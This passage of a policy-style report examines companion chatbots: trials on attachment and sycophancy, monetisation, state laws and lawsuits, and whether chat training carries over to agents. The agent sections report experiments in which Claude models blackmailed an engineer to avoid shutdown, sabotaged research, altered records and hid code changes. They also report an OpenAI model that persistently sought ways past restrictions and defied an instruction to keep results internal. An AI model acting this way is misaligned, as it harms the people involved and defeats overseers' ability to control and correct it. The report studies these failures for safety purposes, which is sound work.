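where h is the model's normal internal activity and λ sets the strength. At λ = −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at λ = 1 it sought a relationship most strongly. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table shows differences in points on 0–100 scales, except in the last row. An asterisk marks a statistically clear difference.

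| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4* | +0.6 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4* | +2.1* |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | −4.3* |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7* | +8.6* |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8* | +7.5* |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.06* |

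People therefore rated the relationship-seeking versions more highly and wanted more AI companionship afterwards, but their emotional health was no better. They found these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, people became sadder when conversations ended, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Companies often train on ratings of single conversations. Such ratings would overstate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot a month later and would not show how attached they become.

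Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it changed. About 23% became sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency, though it isn't a clinical diagnosis. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. A larger group, 45%, increased on both measures.

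The slightly worse emotional health of people who discussed emotional topics may not mean that the conversations harmed them. After a month, they were about as well as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, while people who had discussed politics were slightly better. The emotional conversations may have taken time that people could have spent on something more useful. The comparison with the separate group is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

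A chatbot might also change how people feel about their friends. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used a neutral one. They spent no less time with others, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the trial found no clear effect on several of its main outcomes, including whether people felt understood by others. The researchers also chose topics where unquestioning support could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship.

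People may act on a chatbot's advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 British participants. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o, 75% said they had followed its advice, but their wellbeing didn't improve. The researchers measured wellbeing straight after the conversation and again two weeks later (Popular Science, *Stop asking AI for life advice*).

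A chatbot's memory seems to affect users less than repeated use does. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had no effect on users' emotional or social health. Neither trial lasted long enough to test a companion that remembers years of someone's life.

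The longest study followed people who had chosen a companion product for themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were then more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and people with less in-person contact had lower wellbeing. The strength of this route is roughly the product of its two steps:

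−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

A person one standard deviation more involved would thus score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower on wellbeing by this route. The direction is also uncertain. The researchers measured chatbot use and social contact at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. The 63% who didn't answer the second survey may also have differed from those who did.

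### Studies that found benefits

Some experiments have found that companions help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews evidence that talking to one temporarily relieves loneliness, both after a single session and over a week. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. De Freitas and colleagues, who exposed the manipulative goodbyes, also cite their own earlier finding that companions reduce loneliness because people feel heard.

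The same review describes a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved students' wellbeing compared with that of students who didn't get it. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Participants had briefly met that person face to face, which may have helped.

These results are compatible with the less encouraging trials. Kirk and colleagues also found that people's mood was better after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month and users' health didn't improve. A companion chatbot may comfort someone on a lonely evening without making them less lonely in general. The product's purpose probably matters too, since a wellness app can encourage habits that a chatbot playing a boyfriend doesn't.

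All the longer trials used models, such as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, that newer ones have since overtaken. Average effects near zero could also hide serious harm to a few people, or large benefits to others.

### How companies earn from companionship

Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. When De Freitas and colleagues tested the six apps, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras. A simple formula shows why the source of income matters:

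profit from a user = L × (s + a × m − c × m).

Here L is the number of months the user stays, s the monthly subscription, m the number of messages per month, a the advertising income per message, and c the cost of answering each message.

A company that sells advertising earns more when users send more messages, but one that charges a flat subscription earns more only if the extra use keeps people paying. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and sends 1,000 messages, which cost the company $2 to answer. A trick that makes the subscriber send 10% more messages costs another 20 cents a month and earns nothing unless the subscriber stays longer. If a second user sends as many messages and pays nothing, but sees $4 worth of advertisements per 1,000 messages, the same trick adds 20 cents of profit a month.

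The farewell study provides only weak evidence that advertising is to blame for manipulative replies. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which carried advertisements, had the highest rates of manipulative replies, but Chai also carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such replies. General assistants may face similar pressure, since Axios suggested that more personal use of ChatGPT could boost advertising.

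Romantic and adult features can make users more attached to a product. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions similar to grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults, which could create some of the same attachment to ChatGPT. Neither case shows how much money such features earn, and people may miss a feature simply because they enjoyed it.

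OpenAI has said it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, and some of its decisions support this. It withdrew the April 2025 update even though test users had liked it, and it retired GPT-4o despite protests from attached users. Companies also have a business reason to care about more than time spent, since in Chai's 30-day test, the reward that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back.

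OpenAI's internal goal in late 2025 was to increase daily active users by 5%, and Meta found that users who gave more hearts were more likely to come back. Neither daily active users nor hearts show whether people are better off. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that people can trust a chatbot and want to return to it even when it serves them badly.

More trials like OpenAI's with MIT could provide better evidence. If fewer people returned to the version that left them better off, the company's choice between the two versions would show whether it put users' wellbeing or retention first.

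## Laws, lawsuits and data terms

The United States regulated companion chatbots lightly until late 2025. When Shazeer compared his product to a comic book in 2023, no state had a law written for such chatbots. General laws still barred companies from deceiving consumers, and a federal privacy law limited what they could collect from children under 13. Customers injured by a defective product could sue its maker, though nobody knew whether courts would treat a chatbot as a product. California had required some bots to identify themselves since 2019, but only when they tried to sell something or influence a vote.

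In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did little to keep children out. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for lacking a valid legal basis for its processing, an adequate privacy notice and working age checks. The fine did not concern anything Replika had told users. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

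China's 2023 rules for generative AI covered services offered to the public and exempted companies that used the models only internally. Providers had to guard against minors relying too much on their services. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots. The draft would require providers to remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over when a user threatens suicide, and get separate consent before training on users' conversations.

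The European Union's AI Act has no special category for companion chatbots. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI. A companion that is merely hard to stop using would probably not meet the test of significant harm.

### The first American laws

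New York's law was the first to take effect, on November 5, 2025. It requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking, direct the user to crisis services and interrupt long sessions with regular notices, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. California's SB 243 followed on January 1, 2026. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists similar duties, along with annual reports to the state and a right for injured users to sue.

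By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists enacted laws in 15 states because it includes laws on other kinds of chatbot, such as those that offer therapy.

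| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2025 | New York's first companion law |
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 243 |
| During 2026 | Hawaii's law |
| During 2027 | Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's ban on "unsafe" companion features for minors |
| July 1, 2027 | Most of California's second law, on child safety |
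| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits under California's second law |

All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Ten also protect minors, generally by limiting sexual content, emotional manipulation and tricks that prolong use. Several forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals, which is relevant to products like Character.AI, whose users were calling video game characters their therapists in 2023.

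The laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate almost any public service that simulates human conversation, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Most of the other laws cover only chatbots that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Even this narrower definition probably covers some general assistants, because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company advertises it.

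For adults, most of these laws require little beyond disclosure and crisis referral. Disclosure may not achieve much, because in Cheng and colleagues' experiments flattering advice had the same effect on people's judgment when they knew it came from an AI. Crisis referral is more useful, but only for users whose messages show they are in danger. Someone whose chatbot is slowly confirming a delusion may never trigger a referral, although several states have extended their protocols to other severe crises.

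Protections for minors have a different weakness. In most of the twelve states, they apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is under 18, so a company that asks users little about their age has fewer duties. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia does so where the risk of sexual content justifies it.

Few of the early laws dealt with flattery, the behaviour that training on users' approval most reliably produces. In Gluck and Fryc's list of enacted laws, only Washington's is marked as covering sycophancy. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter laws, classed nine of the 13 laws enacted by June 2026 as protecting only against "extreme harms", its own label, in *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. Tobey and colleagues give the same states more credit for restricting manipulation.

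Tennessee regulates training directly, which is unusual. Public Citizen lists an enacted law that makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. An earlier version, described in JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, would have made it a felony, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or simulate certain emotional relationships. The word "knowingly" would matter a great deal in a case like Meta's hearts experiment, where the extra safety violations were an unintended side effect.

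### California's audits

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Under California's proposed regulations, asking users for their age would not be enough.

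From July 2027, a company that admits minors must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. By default, the chatbot can't remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child can use it for at most an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, praising a child excessively, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support or discouraging breaks. The rule on discouraging breaks would cover many of the replies that simulated users received when they said goodbye in the study by De Freitas and colleagues.

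The text, which CalMatters hosts, requires companies to get an independent audit by January 2029, every two years after that, and before any substantial change that their own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The full report stays confidential, but the company must publish a summary. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers most businesses that make only companion products, including some of the companies most dependent on emotional conversation.

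According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a trade coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the bill too prescriptive, and another group had argued that it would burden start-ups disproportionately. The exemption partly addresses the concern about start-ups. The coalition's objection has some merit for companies such as Chai and Meta that learn by releasing many versions. A change counts as substantial if it materially alters how a chatbot functions or performs, which is what a company training for more engagement is trying to do. One assessment can cover a set of similar chatbots, so the law need not stop rapid testing, but it makes each significant change to a product for children more expensive.

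State prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue. The law appears to leave a six-month gap, because it repeals SB 243's rules for minors in January 2027 and most of the replacements don't begin until July.

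### New York's ban on features

On October 28, 2026, New York's governor signed a law that lists 12 "unsafe" features companies may not offer to minors, including flattery, personal opinions, emotional appeals, claims to be human and suggestions of a personal relationship. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a covered companion as any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, which includes general assistants. Customer service and research tools are exempt only if they can't answer questions on other subjects. Tools that businesses use internally are exempt altogether. The same model can therefore face strict rules as a companion but none under this law as an internal office assistant, which is the opposite of the premise behind using companions as a testing ground.

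Supporters and critics both regard the law as demanding. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the head of Common Sense Media calls it the country's strongest law of its kind. In the same article, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, objects that several of its terms are broad or undefined. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse), she says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old "I think your opening paragraph is excellent" may be giving an honest assessment, but it has also praised the user and presented the praise as its own opinion.

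The rule on memory could interfere with safety. It forbids a chatbot to use information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. OpenAI's safety summaries use earlier signs of suicide risk in this way, and OpenAI reports that the summaries improve ChatGPT's replies. California's definition of memory makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe. New York's text has none, though the attorney general can write rules for applying that text.

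Each violation can cost up to $25,000, and a court may order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has won similar orders in privacy cases since 2021. Such an order could be far more expensive than a fine for a developer that trains on its own chatbot traffic. If a few thousand unlawfully obtained conversations went into a large training run, the developer couldn't simply remove their influence from the finished model, and might have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version. The law bans features, though, and doesn't define when a conversation is unlawfully obtained, so a court would have to decide whether that includes everything a minor typed to a chatbot with a banned feature.

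Opponents also doubt that such laws will help. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) that New York's bill could eliminate tutors that adapt to a pupil and drive teenagers towards foreign or underground companions. In the think tank report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) lists "scapegoat sycophancy" and "regulate time limits" among the things lawmakers should avoid. The experiments on people support the objection to time limits more than the objection to blaming sycophancy. They found that flattery makes people less willing to repair a quarrel, whereas long use is linked to loneliness but could be either its cause or its result. But nearly all of those experiments studied adults, so they are a poor basis for deciding what is safe for a 13-year-old.

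More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November, up from 98 in 34 states in late August. One of these bills, which has passed Michigan's senate, would restrict the data companies can use for further training.

### Congress and the regulators

Federal agencies have asked questions but set few rules. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit harm to young users and how they make money from engagement. The FTC didn't accuse any of them of breaking the law.

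The House of Representatives passed a package of online safety measures for children on June 29, 2026. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure put the package's future in doubt. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and several senators called the House package "toothless". One Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little about AI and noted that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it.

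Medicine and finance are still more tightly regulated than companion chatbots in important ways. A company that sells software to diagnose or treat disease in the United States often needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration first. A lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, even when software made the decision. The EU treats credit scoring and many medical uses of AI as high-risk, though it has postponed the AI Act's duties for them to December 2027 and August 2028. Neither California nor New York requires a regulator to approve a companion chatbot before release, and California leaves the first assessment of risk to the company.

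California's Adam's Law stops companies from avoiding medical rules by calling a product a friend. A company must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device.

### What families and states allege

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to a chatbot version of a television character, that it had engaged him in sexual conversations, and that the company had knowingly offered children a dangerous product. Google said it had not designed or managed the app. Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as free speech, and cited failed lawsuits over music, films and games.

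In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to continue. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she let Garcia pursue claims about defects in the app's design. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume the allegations are true, so she did not find that the chatbot caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, without a trial to decide the question of cause.

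Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family, given him information about suicide methods and offered to help with a suicide note. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts before he began using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

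Politicians have sometimes presented the family's account as fact. A press release from the California State Senate states that Raine died "after coaching by ChatGPT", which the family alleges and OpenAI disputes.

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more cases against OpenAI, four of them over suicides. States then began to sue, and Kentucky's case against Character.AI was reportedly the first by a state against a companion chatbot company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. In October 2026, Levy reported, eight states accused OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. One activist called it the most significant coordinated action states had taken against an AI company.

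The number of deaths among users can't show that chatbots cause suicide. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, a group as large as ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would include about

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000

suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Transcripts are better evidence, because they show what the chatbot wrote to a person in danger and when, though even a terrible reply may not have changed the outcome.

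The premise that the stakes are low, in Christiano's sense, is false even if no one proves that a chatbot caused harm in any particular case. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent talk to ChatGPT each week, and a bad reply to one of them could contribute to a death. The commercial stakes have also grown, though it is hard to say by how much because the settlements are secret.

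### New limits on young users

In December 2024, after the first lawsuits, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers and reminders about time spent. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with characters.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. The timing suggests that lawsuits and political pressure influenced all three companies, though each had other reasons to act, including its own evidence of harm.

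These limits also change what a company can learn. Once it removes teenagers, its logs no longer include their conversations or the failures that only teenagers would have revealed. Some teenagers will claim to be adults, and if the company believes them, it will treat their messages as evidence of what adults want.

### Which conversations companies may use

Companies can train on consumer chats largely because their terms allow it unless the user objects. The table gives the main terms as of late 2025. Consumer terms cover free and individual paid accounts.

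| | Training on consumer chats | How long the company keeps them | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | No training by default |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it, with the switch already on in the notice to existing users | Up to five years with permission, otherwise a 30-day retention period | No training under commercial terms |
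| Google (Gemini) | Yes, unless the user switches off saved activity | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | No training on Workspace chats without permission |

Before August 2025, Anthropic generally didn't train on consumer conversations unless users sent feedback or its safety systems flagged the conversation. Meta also trains on conversations with its assistant, and since December 2025 it has used them in most countries to choose which advertisements and posts people see.

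OpenAI's terms allow it to train on an entire conversation if the user rates one of the replies, even if the user has opted out of training. The training data OpenAI gets from users who have opted out is therefore a skewed sample, mainly conversations that pleased or annoyed them enough to rate a reply.

Courts can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September. Adam's Law contains a similar exception for safety. If a company knows that a child was seriously harmed, or has warned a parent of an imminent threat, it must keep for three years its records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm.

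A consumer accepts these terms with a click, while a hospital or bank negotiates a contract and usually refuses to share its data. US health privacy rules also restrict how a hospital and its contractors may use what a patient tells them, but they generally don't apply when the same person tells a companion app the same thing. A company can therefore learn how people talk about illness, debt or divorce far more easily from consumer chat than from the professionals who deal with these problems.

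This access is becoming less certain. From July 2027, Adam's Law will prevent companies from using a child's personal information from a chatbot except to provide the service, protect users or meet legal obligations. A company that doesn't check ages will have to apply the same limit to everyone. A company could argue that training a better model is part of providing the service, but that argument would be weaker for an unrelated coding model. The rule may not cover conversations from which the company has removed all identifying details.

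### When a companion app rents its model

Many companion apps pay to use another company's model through an API, a connection that sends each message to the model's owner and returns the reply. The app company holds the accounts, conversation history and user signals. The model's owner often keeps the text for a limited time to detect abuse. OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days by default and doesn't train on it unless the app company agrees.

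A frontier developer may therefore learn about misuse of a model it rents out without learning much about companionship. OpenAI could monitor AI Dungeon's stories for abuse, but Latitude held the players' accounts and knew which stories they came back to. Developers sometimes buy permission to use customers' data. OpenAI has offered some API customers free use of its models in return for sharing their data, and OpenRouter similarly gives a discount for sharing data.

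OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. A companion company that later wants to train its own model can keep its users' messages and heart reactions, but the OpenAI model's replies may be off limits for training. If the company instead runs an open model on its own machines, it keeps all the conversation data without sharing any with the model's developer.

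According to Eichen and Leong's analysis of the state companion laws, the company that offers a chatbot to the public is legally responsible for it, whichever model it uses. This gives model owners some protection from those laws, but not necessarily from lawsuits. Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, and Google joined the settlement.

When a chatbot company goes bankrupt, its users' conversations can pass to a new owner. Character.AI's were among its most valuable assets, because another developer would need them to continue its work. US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal information that would break the company's privacy policy, and a court can appoint an ombudsman to advise it on such a sale. But many privacy policies allow the transfer of data when a business changes owners, so a company that users have never heard of may end up owning what they confided to a fictional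 character.

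## Evidence on whether lessons from chat carry over to agents

Companion chat is worth much more to a frontier developer if it also helps build safe agents. A lesson from consoling a widower can carry over to repairing a database only if the two jobs have something important in common.

Chatbots and agents may run on the same model. People use Claude both to talk about their marriages and to write software, so a change Anthropic makes for one purpose can affect the other. By contrast, training for Meta's AI Studio characters affects only their specialised version of Llama unless Meta reuses the data or methods elsewhere. Chatbots and agents may also face similar pressures, such as training that rewards users' approval or a user who keeps rejecting their answers. They may also fail in similar ways. A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan and an agent that reports an unfinished job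 as done both please the user but leave them misinformed.

### Training on conversations can change agents

The most direct evidence that lessons from chat carry over to agents comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They studied agentic misalignment, in which an agent takes a clearly harmful action to reach a goal or protect itself. In one invented scenario, Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*.

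The team trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, then measured how often each copy took the harmful option in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training material | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, keeping only good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
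| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations that advise a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations involved no tools, and the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

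However, Claude wrote these conversations, not members of the public. It invented the dilemmas, drafted the advice and then rewrote that advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Real users could supply more varied dilemmas, but their ratings would be a poor substitute for the rewriting.

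Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the chat reward model from Claude's ordinary training to choose examples of good behaviour by agents, but the result was worse than the 15% in the table. They think the reward model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in an agent's situation.

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the training material on good behaviour was chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this was largely responsible for the agents' blackmail. Adding chats that listed tools the model didn't need made agents' behaviour improve faster. The longer account calls this effect substantial, while the shorter one calls it small but significant.

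Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. But the company had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In July 2026, Anthropic described other failures in simulated agent work on its research blog, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

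### Drifting from the usual character

Emotional conversation can change how a model behaves even without further training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models drift from the helpful assistant character that post-training gives them. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and as ordinary assistants. For each model, they subtracted its average internal activity in the roles from its average activity as an assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how closely it is keeping to the assistant character.

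Another AI model then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near their usual character when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted much further when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is self-aware. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three AI systems played the user. The messages that tended to cause drift were those in which the user revealed vulnerability, demanded that the model describe its inner experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice. Companion products presumably receive many messages of all three kinds.

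Drift from the assistant character made harmful replies more likely but did not guarantee them. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions and followed each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful requests. A model's distance from the assistant after the opening correlated with its rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, since demons gave more harmful replies than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant. In a longer conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

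It is less clear that this drift would affect an agent. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, so a technical request would probably bring the model back towards its usual character, even after a long emotional conversation.

Some evidence suggests that character also matters in agent work. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and companion products often rename models. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that a pattern of internal activity that Anthropic's researchers labelled "desperation" made an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail and to cheat on a coding task. But neither result comes from an agent that had just had an emotional conversation.

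Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift, called activation capping. Let h be the model's internal activity at one layer, ⟨h, v⟩ its position along the axis and τ the lowest position allowed. The method replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the model's position is 3, the method adds 2v, which moves it back to 5. If its position is already above 5, nothing changes.

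Capping cut harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined score on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A developer could try the same cap on an agent. Companion companies would find it harder to use because their characters depend on the model leaving the assistant role.

### Why chat safety is a weak guide to agent safety

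*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) calls it a "category error" to try to make agents safe by training them to refuse requests, as developers do with chatbots. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous in themselves, so a model can learn to recognise them. But whether deleting a customer's records is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it, and the model may not be able to tell from the text it sees. The paper concludes that training can't make an agent's actions safe, so developers should give each agent only the permissions it needs and enforce those limits from outside the model.

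The fall from 22% to about 1% in Anthropic's experiment is evidence against the claim that training can't help. But blackmail is wrong whatever permissions an agent has. That claim is stronger for everyday decisions that depend on an agent's permissions, such as whether it may publish a file or spend money. For those decisions, limits outside the model are safer.

Findings about chat training don't always hold for agents either. Earlier work on chat found that training a safe model to be more helpful could make it much less safe. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in agents on 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. Models trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains, whereas a developer relying on the chat results would have expected a much larger loss.

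Safety may carry over poorly even from one agent task to another. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a teacher that worked safely or one that ignored safety. The models imitated both about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher considerably less well than the other.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that learning to respect restrictions on one task partly transferred to another. A model that had learned to respect them on a reporting task committed no violations in 48 attempts at that task. When it had to allocate resources instead, it committed violations in 17 of 62 attempts (27.4%), compared with 28 (45.2%) for a model trained only to do its task well.

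General safety tests can also miss differences in how models behave as agents. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared several models after training them on examples of agents using tools. All of them got worse by similar amounts on general tests, such as those for truthfulness and toxic language, but they differed clearly in agentic misalignment.

These studies suggest that developers need to train and test agents on agents' own tasks. The main exception is training on ethical-advice conversations, which Kutasov and colleagues think worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. There is little reason to expect the same from training on the hearts users give to romantic role-plays.

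### What internal use exposed

Some agent failures appeared only when developers began using the models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. OpenAI had not caught this behaviour with its existing tests. It noticed the problem during limited, monitored internal use and paused access.

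In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results only on an internal channel, but the model instead followed the rules of a public competition, which called for entrants to post results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other competitors had already seen the new method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. The company says improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures. When it replayed a small set of earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the following several weeks.

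Consumer chat had given some warning of this. ChatGPT's safeguards had become less reliable in long conversations, and the new model's memory for instructions similarly got worse as a task went on. The causes may differ, but the earlier problem was a good reason to test agents on long tasks. Chat could not have revealed the model's persistence in getting past technical restrictions, because a chatbot without tools has no way to bypass them.

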